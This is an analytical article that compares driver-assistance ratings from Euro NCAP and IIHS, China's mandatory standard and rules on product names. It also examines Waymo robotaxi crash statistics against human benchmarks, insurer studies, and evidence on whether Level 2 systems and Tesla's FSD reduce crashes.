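It then adds the score for safety backup, for a total of up to 200 points. A car needs 160 points for "Very Good", 140 for "Good", 120 for "Moderate" and 100 for "Entry".

In June 2025 Euro NCAP graded nine cars under an earlier version of the protocol. The Kia EV3, Porsche Macan, Renault 5 and Toyota bZ4X were Very Good, the Mazda CX-80 and XPENG G9 were Good, and the MG ZS, Tesla Model S and Volvo EX30 were Moderate, according to Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025). The detailed scores of two of them, from Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model S Autopilot* (2025) and Euro NCAP's *Kia EV3 Highway Driving Assist 2* (2025), show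 how the rule works:

| | Tesla Model S | Kia EV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle assistance (of 100) | 96.1 | 75.7 |
| Driver engagement (of 100) | 30.9 | 74.6 |
| – name, marketing and instructions (of 25) | 10.0 | 23.0 |
| – display of system status (of 25) | 14.9 | 23.6 |
| – driver monitoring (of 20) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| – cooperation with the driver's steering (of 25) | 1.0 | 23.0 |
| Assistance competence | 30% | 74% |
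| Safety backup | 94% | 88% |
| Grade | Moderate | Very Good |

The Tesla drove much better than the Kia in these tests but received a grade two steps lower. Its score for assistance competence would be the same whether its steering and braking were perfect or two-thirds worse than they are.

The cap exists because good assistance changes what the driver does. The commuter stays alert when the system drifts out of its lane every few minutes, but she has little reason to watch when it drives for weeks without an error. She still has to act when it meets something it can't handle, so the rest of the car must do more to keep her attentive as the system improves.

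One objection to the cap is that it discards a real safety benefit, since a car that brakes reliably for a stationary lorry protects an inattentive driver better than one that doesn't. Euro NCAP partly addresses this by counting collision avoidance under safety backup, where the Tesla did very well. The objection still has some merit, because the cap rests on a judgement about human behaviour. That judgement is reasonable, but nobody has measured how many points of engagement make up for a point of assistance.

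The table also shows that a car's overall grade is a poor measure of its driver monitoring. The Tesla and the Kia both got 5 points out of 20 for monitoring. About half of the gap between their engagement scores comes from the steering test. In the current version of that test, a driver at 72 km/h steers within her lane as if to avoid a pothole, and the testers measure how hard she has to turn the wheel and whether the assistance stays on. The Tesla resisted and then switched its steering assistance off. A driver who loses the assistance whenever she steers may learn not to steer, which is a problem if she needs to swerve.

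Lock-outs make the comparison even harder to explain. Euro NCAP called the Volvo's way of keeping hands on the wheel unsafe because the car never locked out a driver who ignored repeated alerts. The Kia's data sheet records the same omission, yet the Kia was rated Very Good. The Tesla did have a lock-out, but it checked the driver only through steering input, even though it had a camera in the cabin. A buyer who wants a car that will catch her looking at her phone can't rely on the grade alone.

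The current protocol, which took effect in January 2026, puts more weight on this. A car whose only hands-on sensor measures torque gets no points for that sensor. Detecting phone use is worth up to 8 points, more than detecting any other type of distraction. A car can earn 4 bonus points, within the same overall cap, if it locks out a driver after detecting them looking away three times within half an hour. The system must also switch itself off within ten seconds if the camera stops working, so drivers can no longer get around the monitoring by taping over the lens. A car that gets less than half the points for either driver monitoring or steering cooperation loses all its driver monitoring points in the star rating, which many more buyers look at.

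### The American safeguard ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, publishes narrower safeguard ratings, which consider only whether a car prevents misuse, not how well its system drives. To earn the top rating of "good", a car must monitor the driver's gaze and hand position, use several types of escalating alert, and involve the driver in automatic lane changes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024). Among other requirements, the system must not work when the driver's seat belt is unfastened.

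IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covered 14 systems and rated none of them "good". Lexus's Teammate with Advanced Drive was "acceptable", General Motors' Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist with Navi-Link (names from PropertyCasualty360) were "marginal", and the other eleven were "poor". Both of Tesla's systems were rated "poor", as was Ford's BlueCruise, which drivers were using in two fatal crashes in early 2024.

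Highway Driving Assist 2 from Genesis was rated poor in America, while a system with the same name from its sister brand Kia was rated Very Good in Europe. The cars, the software and the year of the test differ, but the ratings probably diverge mainly because the two organisations scored different things. The Kia earned its European grade largely through clear instructions, cooperative steering and good emergency braking. It got only a quarter of the European points for driver monitoring.

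These results are getting old. Euro NCAP's *Press & media* page lists no new round of assistance grades between December 2025 and mid-October 2026, and IIHS's list of news releases from May to October 2026 contains no new safeguard ratings. Manufacturers update the software much more often than the two organizations publish new results. For example, the Tesla systems in the IIHS tests ran software from before a December 2023 recall, as Automotive Fleet pointed out.

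### China's mandatory standard and the American gap

China has gone further than ratings with a mandatory national standard for combined driver assistance, GB 47955-2026 (MarkLines, *China officially releases mandatory national standard for combined driver assistance systems*, 2026). Its industry ministry announced the standard on 2 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026), the standard sets separate requirements for single-lane systems, multi-lane systems and navigation-assisted systems that follow a route. It also covers data recording, instructions and user training.

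The Chinese drafters took much of their technical content from UN Regulation 171. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, compared an earlier draft with the UN text and found differences in driver monitoring, the rules for switching the system off, the test scenarios and the pass/fail criteria. The draft would phase in the requirements from January 2027, so cars already on sale may get more time than new models.

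In the United States, by contrast, no federal safety standard requires a Level 2 car to monitor its driver. Manufacturers certify their own cars, so no federal agency checks before sale whether the commuter's car would detect that she is using her phone. NHTSA can act only after cars are on sale. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars and strengthened Autopilot's alerts with a software update. American buyers therefore depend mostly on manufacturers' own choices and on ratings that manufacturers are free to ignore.

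### Product names

Drivers usually hear a system's name long before they read its manual, which they may never do. In 2019, IIHS surveyed about 2,000 American drivers, telling them only the names of five assistance systems. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other names the figure was 33% or lower, even though one of them, Super Cruise, was a system that allowed hands-free driving. The survey measured first impressions of the names, and owners may learn more about what their systems can do, but people who borrow or rent a car often know little more than the name.

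Euro NCAP gives a driver-assistance system 10 points if its name contains "assist" or a variation of it, and 5 if the name is neutral. Euro NCAP's rules prohibit names that contain "auto", "pilot" or "self-drive". The penalty is mild by itself, since the Model S would still have been rated Moderate with ten more points for engagement.

Pilots have to supervise an aircraft's autopilot, and Tesla's defenders argue that this makes the name "Autopilot" accurate. But pilots also train for years to learn what the system can't do, while a car buyer gets only the name and a handbook. In its comments on the Model S, Euro NCAP found that Tesla's handbook described the system's limits correctly but its promotional material suggested automation, and warned that the two together could confuse people.

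California handled the matter under consumer law. In 2022 its Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the department adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to comply before any suspension. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and it dropped the suspension. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". The department had to prove only that the names were misleading, which is much easier than proving that they had caused a crash.

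Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes it a criminal offence for a business to market a car with claims likely to confuse customers about whether it can drive itself safely and legally without supervision. The government can also reserve particular words for cars it has authorised as self-driving, and using one of these words to sell a Level 2 car would then be an offence too. An accurate sentence in the handbook wouldn't necessarily make a misleading advertisement legal, because the test is whether people are likely to be confused.

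### Drivers after months of use

Euro NCAP and IIHS have professionals test the car over a short period. According to Automotive Fleet, IIHS staff repeat each test several times, on a closed track where possible; on public roads, a second employee sits in the passenger seat and watches the traffic and the car's systems. For driver monitoring, Euro NCAP starts with a dossier in which the manufacturer describes its system and predicts the score. The laboratory then spot-checks the claims.

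Such a test can show that an alarm sounds when a tester looks at her lap for four seconds. But the commuter makes 200 motorway trips a year, and she can learn from them that nothing happens if she looks down for three. The current Euro NCAP protocol partly addresses this by giving points for detecting repeated short glances. It can't measure whether she still takes the alarm seriously after hearing it several hundred times, or whether false alarms have taught her to ignore it. A very sensitive monitor might score well in the laboratory but annoy its owner so much that she leaves the system off or looks for a way to defeat it.

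Crash reports don't easily fill this gap. IIHS reported in August 2026 that American police usually fail to note when a driver in a crash was talking, texting or handling a phone. If the commuter runs into a stopped van while reading a message, the police report may well omit the phone. Researchers have to record ordinary owners in their own cars for months to learn what people do with these systems once the novelty has worn off.

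## Crash records of driverless cars

Crash records are easier to interpret for driverless cars than for Level 2 cars, because the drivers supervising Level 2 cars prevent some crashes. But establishing a crash rate takes many miles of driving, and judging it requires an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets. Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to attempt this comparison, so nearly all the evidence concerns its cars.

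### How many miles without a death

If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, a fleet drives n miles without one with probability e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of λ at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If driverless cars travel 100 million miles without a fatal crash, their true rate could still be as high as three fatal crashes per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence. The overall rate on American roads is about one death per 100 million miles.

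In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it matched the human death rate. They put that rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Some of the comparisons they considered would take hundreds of billions of miles, and they concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car's safety before release.

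Commercial fleets now cover such distances much faster. Waymo (2026) reported in March that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

The 3/n limit applies only if there were no fatal crashes. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, as saying that the system and the way people use it must also stay the same throughout. Waymo changes its software and keeps expanding to new streets, and people have died in crashes that involved its cars.

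### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
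|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The reduction is largest for serious crashes, but that figure is based on the fewest events. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, a reduction of 94.8%. This implies that human drivers would have had about 58, while Waymo's cars had about 3. The city figures are consistent with this, implying one serious crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere.

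The count of three crashes is small, and chance could have made it one or six. The standard 95% interval for a Poisson count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. A fleet averaging 0.6 crashes would have three or more only 2.5% of the time, and a fleet averaging 8.8 would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing these limits by the 58 crashes expected at the human rate gives 1% to 15% of that rate, or a reduction of 85% to 99%. This treats the benchmark as exact. Random error in the benchmark hardly matters because human drivers cover so many miles, but mistakes in how Waymo constructed it could change the result.

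The count of serious crashes seems to have stopped rising. In its March 2026 post, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes over 170 million miles, which again works out to about three crashes. The last 100 million of those miles therefore apparently added none, when human drivers would have had about 20. Delayed police reports may explain part of this, because Waymo uses them to check severity and lists a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication.

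The number will probably rise soon. In July 2026 a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence, so this one should raise the city's count from zero, even though the other driver seems to have caused it.

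The less severe crashes are numerous enough to sort by type. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo sorted them into eleven types in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, as Jang notes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The same pattern holds in the longer record. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with a benchmark of 404, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with 169. This is to be expected, since the cars don't run red lights or fall asleep but can't stop other drivers from running into them.

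### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires under its Standing General Order of 2021. Companies must report crashes in which automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. For driverless cars, the order originally covered practically any contact that caused damage. One report described a car that scraped its undercarriage while turning into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 lets companies omit many injury-free crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage, but not those in which their own car struck something. NHTSA mainly wanted to find defects and didn't design the order for comparisons with human drivers.

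Human drivers don't have to report every minor collision. Waymo starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and keeps only passenger vehicles. It then makes two adjustments.

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises the benchmark for injury crashes from about 2.6 to 3.77 per million miles and the reduction from 74% to 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may slightly understate its advantage.

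The other adjustment is for location. Robotaxis follow passenger demand and drive mostly in dense districts, where human drivers crash more often than in the suburbs. Waymo therefore weights each small area of a city by how much its own cars drive there. When it introduced this method in 2024, the benchmark rose by 29% for injury crashes and 18% for airbag deployments, according to Waymo's release notes (2025). If the effect is still 29% and we undo both adjustments, the injury benchmark falls to about 2.0 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would still be about two-thirds lower, so the adjustments would explain only part of its advantage.

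A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the fair comparison for human drivers is crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. In 2022 Americans had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so dividing crashes by miles makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are in this comparison.

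Researchers have collected such advice in the RAVE checklist (for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), under which studies should compare driverless cars with human drivers using the same definition of a crash, in the same place and on the same kind of road. Staff of Waymo and of IIHS, the insurers' research group, helped write it.

The benchmark doesn't cover freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them for a useful comparison. It also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record doesn't show how safely the cars drive in it.

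It also describes average drivers, not the competent and careful driver described in the UN rules. In simulations, Waymo compares its cars with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard. But nobody knows how many miles real people drive in that state, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. To match Waymo's injury crash rate, careful drivers would need a rate less than one-fifth of the average driver's. That would be difficult, since careless drivers also run into careful ones.

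### Studies by insurers

In July 2026 IIHS published a study that avoids Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduced 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without an actual crash. They then read the narratives of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of these incidents and, to be cautious, counted both answers as reportable.

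Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The results by city varied more. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was slightly higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. The San Francisco figure includes minor crashes, which Californian police records often miss, so it isn't directly comparable with the 90% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports there. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS figures imply a reduction of about 76%. The study also found only three police-reportable collisions with cyclists, so the rate could be anywhere from 62% below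 the human rate to almost four times the human rate. Waymo's longer record, with 9 injury crashes involving cyclists against 65 expected, is much better evidence.

Quartz reported that critics have called for more independent evaluation because much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. The IIHS study is only partly independent, since it used its own coding and analysis but took the mileage from Waymo and the crash narratives from the companies that operated the cars. If there were no real reduction, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage threefold to produce the 68% figure, which seems very unlikely for a company that also reports to regulators.

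The wording of the narratives is a more realistic worry. Jang used a language model to classify, from the narratives, which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded areas of damage indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only 7. Jang concluded that the operators' framing had influenced the model's answers, and it might influence human readers too.

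Insurance claims provide evidence about crashes that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers from the same postcodes. In the first study, over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims. The follow-up, over 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. It also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic braking and similar aids. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so Waymo's advantage isn't mainly due to its cars being newer.

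Liability claims also come closer to measuring fault, since people claim against the party they hold responsible. The measure is imperfect because Waymo's cameras record every collision, which may discourage false claims that an ordinary driver couldn't disprove, while some people may be more willing to claim against a large company.

### Deaths in crashes involving a Waymo

At least three fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025 an empty Waymo was stopped in traffic in San Francisco when an SUV hit the car behind it at extreme speed and pushed that car into the Waymo. One person died, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn right. He fell into the road, and a second car hit him and drove off, according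 to Boing Boing (2025). In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The Waymo doesn't appear to have started any of these crashes. But the San Francisco and Tempe crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles, so the bound for zero fatal crashes doesn't apply to that record. With two fatal crashes over that distance, the upper limit on Waymo's fatal crash rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.1 if there had been none.

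To compare this with human drivers, we need their rate of involvement in fatal crashes, not the deaths per mile that Kalra and Paddock used. The IIHS study provides this rate. From 2021 to 2024, human drivers in Waymo's areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six over the distance Waymo's cars drove. If six is the true average, the probability of two or fewer is about 6%. This weakly suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes, but it falls short of the usual standard of evidence, and one more crash would raise the probability to 15%. Waymo says it has too few miles for a significant result on deaths.

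The count of two against six is fair because both sides include crashes like the one in San Francisco, where the Waymo was standing still. The human benchmark also contains many drivers who were hit while waiting at a light, so if we left such crashes out of Waymo's count, we would have to remove them from the benchmark too. The record for serious injuries also includes such crashes, since by Waymo's definition the two fatal crashes should be among its three serious ones.

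### Empty cars, new software and new streets

Robotaxis often drive empty, with nobody inside to be injured. About half of the Waymos in the police-reportable crashes that IIHS studied were empty. Jang estimated the effect by comparing the share of crashes that caused an injury, which was 66% for human drivers, 28% for driverless cars overall, and 44% for driverless cars with someone inside. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes, which is a good reply to the claim that empty seats explain most of the reduction.

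Driving without passengers also adds to a robotaxi's total mileage. If a third of its miles are empty, it drives 1.5 miles for every mile with a passenger. Waymo's injury crashes would then come to about 1.0 per million passenger-carrying miles, which is 73% below the human benchmark instead of 82%. Human taxi drivers also drive without passengers, but people driving their own cars are usually going somewhere themselves.

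Robotaxis would cause a net rise in injury crashes if they added more than about 4.6 miles of driving for every human-driven mile they replaced. Each replaced mile avoids 82% of the injury crashes expected from a human-driven mile, and each additional robotaxi mile adds 18% as many. If robotaxis replaced 1% of a city's driving, an increase of less than 5% in total driving would be enough to cancel the gain. Waymo mistakenly claims that the increase would have to exceed 80%. Waymo is probably still right that robotaxis won't cause a net rise, because it would be surprising if each replaced mile led to four or five additional miles.

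The changing software is a harder problem. Waymo has recalled its software several times, and its crash record combines every version. More than 80% of the miles date from after 2024, so the old versions have little effect on the record, and the reduction in injury crashes was 82% in the March, June and autumn 2026 editions. But a good record can't rule out a bad update in the future. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars have two or three injury crashes weekly, so if that rate doubled, the increase would be noticeable within a couple of months. They have a serious crash only about every five months, so if that rate doubled, the increase could go unnoticed for years. Approval of each new version therefore still has to be based on tests and a safety case.

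The record also covers only selected places, and a common objection is that the cars drive only on streets Waymo has already mapped. The benchmark partly addresses this by comparing the cars with people driving in the same areas, but it doesn't show how the cars would do elsewhere. Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies fairly little between its five areas, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This is why the reported reduction is 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles. The same cars could bring a much smaller benefit in a city with safer human drivers.

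Hawkins (2026) reported that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Any comparison of crash rates also leaves out some harms. A robotaxi can block a road or delay an ambulance without hitting anything, and if a patient dies because the ambulance arrived late, the death isn't recorded as a traffic death in any of these databases.

### Tesla, Zoox, Cruise and the Chinese operators

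The federal crash reports cover every company that operates automated cars on American roads, but NHTSA doesn't require companies to report their mileage. For 2021 to 2024, the IIHS study gives these counts, with and without a test driver on board:

| Company | Crashes in the study | Possibly police-reportable | Driverless mileage used in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89 | About 50 million |
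| Cruise | 141 | 50 | None |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 | None |
| Others | 54 | 10 | None |

Waymo has the most crashes in the table, but it also drove far more than the others. The share of reported crashes that were serious enough to involve the police can't replace a crash rate per mile. That share was 35% for Cruise and 18% for Waymo, which could mean that Cruise had more serious crashes per mile or only that it had fewer minor ones.

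Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ended its driverless service in October 2023. California's public utilities regulator collected mileage data on its early operations in San Francisco. Chen and Shladover used the data in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which covered about 1 million driverless miles by Waymo and 750,000 by Cruise, and found that Cruise had a higher crash rate.

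Almost all the crashes in the table for Amazon's Zoox happened with a driver on board, so they reveal little about its driverless service. Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, after the study period, and at first kept an employee in each car. To calculate Tesla's driverless crash rate, a researcher would need its mileage with and without that employee, as well as its crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) states that companies other than Waymo don't provide driverless mileage, so it is impossible to know how often their cars crash.

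Chinese fleets such as Baidu's Apollo Go are outside the American system when they operate in China. A large number of rides, or of miles without a reported death, doesn't show how often the cars crash. To judge their safety, outsiders would need to know the crash rate, which crashes the operator has to report, and how often human drivers crash on the same streets.

Because mileage data were missing, Jang compared the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, instead of how often they crash. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human drivers' crashes, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller. This method can include every company, but 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison came from Waymo. It also can't show whether any company's cars crash less often than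 people do. Teoh and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators require every operator to report monthly mileage, broken down by location and by whether anyone was supervising. Until regulators do, passengers can't rely on Waymo's record to judge the safety of a Tesla or a Zoox.

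## How driver assistance performs with real drivers

Researchers can rarely separate a Level 2 system's effect on safety from its driver's, so they usually ask whether cars with supervised automation crash less often than similar cars without it. Even this is hard to establish, because cars with the automation nearly always have emergency features too, and some of those prevent many crashes by themselves.

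### Emergency braking and lane keeping

Automatic emergency braking acts only when the car is about to hit something. Carmakers and NHTSA pool data on such features in a partnership called PARTS. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million American vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Vehicles with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than vehicles without it. The reduction was 42% for such crashes that caused a death or serious injury. The University of Michigan's transport research institute, UMTRI (2026), found 57% fewer injury crashes of this type among about 12 million General Motors vehicles.

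Both studies compare how often cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often they are hit from behind. They use the second number in place of mileage, since a car's own emergency braking does little to stop other drivers from running into it. Suppose cars without emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 80 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind. If the ratio for cars with emergency braking is 40 to 100, the feature seems to have halved the crashes it could prevent.

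PARTS found much smaller effects from steering features. Cars with lane keeping assistance, which nudges a car back when it starts to leave its lane, ran off the road about 5% less often. For cars that also had lane centring, the continuous steering that Level 2 systems use, the reduction was about 4%. Only the cars with lane centring had a statistically significant reduction in fatal and serious crashes, of 12% (95% interval 1% to 21%). But a significant result in one group and not in the other doesn't establish a difference between them. PARTS also had no record of whether drivers had switched the centring on, and in some cars it may not have been part of a Level 2 system.

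Insurance claims also show a benefit from emergency features. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, studied Mazdas with various combinations of features. Those with emergency braking alone had 13% fewer property damage claims, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). Larger bundles cut claims by up to 39%, as CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026) reported. None of the bundles that HLDI (2025) lists includes lane centring, so these results are not evidence that Level 2 reduces claims.

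### The Nissan and BMW studies

The clearest evidence about supervised automation itself comes from older Nissans and BMWs. According to IIHS (2024), Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with emergency braking and a collision warning had 8% fewer property damage claims, and neither adaptive cruise control nor Nissan's ProPILOT Assist brought any further benefit. HLDI had concluded in an early bulletin that ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, though it called for more research, and its later work didn't support that conclusion. For BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, claims fell by 13% with emergency braking and by 25% when the cars also had adaptive cruise control. Adding BMW's Level 2 system brought no significant further reduction.

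Even the 25% may have little to do with cruise control. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, noted that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which used both a camera and radar. On some models, the simpler braking system worked only up to 35 mph.

Claims data have a larger weakness, because they don't record the type of road. Drivers use Level 2 systems mostly on motorways, while many claims come from minor bumps at low speed. Cicchino, who works at IIHS, therefore turned to police crash reports from 17 states and kept only the rear-end and lane departure crashes that a Level 2 system could plausibly prevent. She compared Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist with Rogues that had only the relevant crash avoidance features:

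| Difference in crash rate with ProPILOT Assist | Motorways (95% interval) | Roads with limits up to 35 mph (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | −26% (−45% to 0%) | −43% (−59% to −20%) |
| Lane departure crashes | −25% (−44% to 0%) | −31% (−49% to −7%) |

Differences in the cars or their owners, rather than ProPILOT Assist itself, probably explain much of the reduction in these crashes. Rogues with the system had about a quarter fewer of them on motorways, but the reductions were at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use it and its lane centring mostly works only behind another vehicle. Headlights may explain part of the difference, because the Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have decent ones, and their advantage in lane departure crashes was greatest in the dark. Headlights matter less for rear-end crashes, since the vehicle ahead has its own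 lights. People who paid extra for ProPILOT Assist may also drive differently.

The check on slow roads isn't conclusive, however, because Cicchino knew each group's total mileage but not how much of it was on motorways. If owners with ProPILOT Assist drive more on motorways, they will have fewer crashes on slow roads simply because they drive less there, and the study will understate any benefit on motorways.

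Cicchino could analyse only lane departure crashes for BMWs, because of the difference in emergency braking. BMWs with the Level 2 system had 11% fewer of these crashes on motorways than BMWs with lane departure prevention alone, but the interval ran from 32% fewer to 17% more. She also cites a study by Leslie and colleagues that found no meaningful difference on motorways between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise.

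### Why a benefit is hard to find

Most drivers leave emergency braking on all the time, and it doesn't change what they do. A Level 2 system works only when the driver turns it on, mostly on roads that are already the safest, and it changes what the driver does while it is running. It also has fewer crashes left to prevent, because emergency braking already stops about half of rear-end crashes and the two systems often use the same sensors. For example, both will miss a motorcycle that their shared radar doesn't detect.

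Cicchino calculated that only 6% of American police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end or unintentional lane departure crashes on interstate highways. If drivers used Level 2 for half of their interstate driving, a perfect system could prevent at most 3% of all crashes, and emergency features would already have prevented some of those.

The studies are also too weak to rule out a useful effect. They record whether a car has the system, not whether it was on. Owners who use Super Cruise have it on for an average of 40% of their miles on the roads where it works. If a Level 2 system cuts the relevant crashes by 25% whenever it is on, and drivers use it for 40% of their motorway miles, cars with the system will have only 10% fewer such crashes, which is well within the BMW interval. A system that raised the risk by 40% whenever it was on would lead to only 16% more of these crashes, which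 is also within the interval.

Some findings suggest that driver assistance could improve safety. Adaptive cruise control is associated with longer following distances and less tailgating. In a study of Cadillac drivers that Cicchino cites, hard braking was less common with Super Cruise engaged than in manual driving under similar conditions. But less hard braking doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes, and Cicchino found "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes in the real world. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, has compared it to convenience features such as power windows and heated seats. That comparison is a little generous, because partial automation, unlike those features, can give drivers a reason to stop watching the road.

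### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla makes the strongest claims for supervised automation. Its North American customers had 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That is one per 5.3 million miles. Electrek reports that Tesla's figure for the average American driver is one per 660,000 miles, so drivers using FSD would seem to crash one-eighth as often.

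Much of that gap comes from using two different definitions of a crash. Two American senators described the problem in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, based partly on a Reuters investigation (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag deployed in its own cars, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* says that Reuters found the statistics inflated by a factor of three. Correcting for that would reduce an eightfold advantage to less than threefold.

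The age of the cars explains some of the remaining difference. The safety engineer Philip Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average car in the American figures is more than 12 years old. Many cars of that age have no automatic emergency braking. The national average also includes teenagers in old cars, while the FSD figures come only from people driving a fairly new Tesla.

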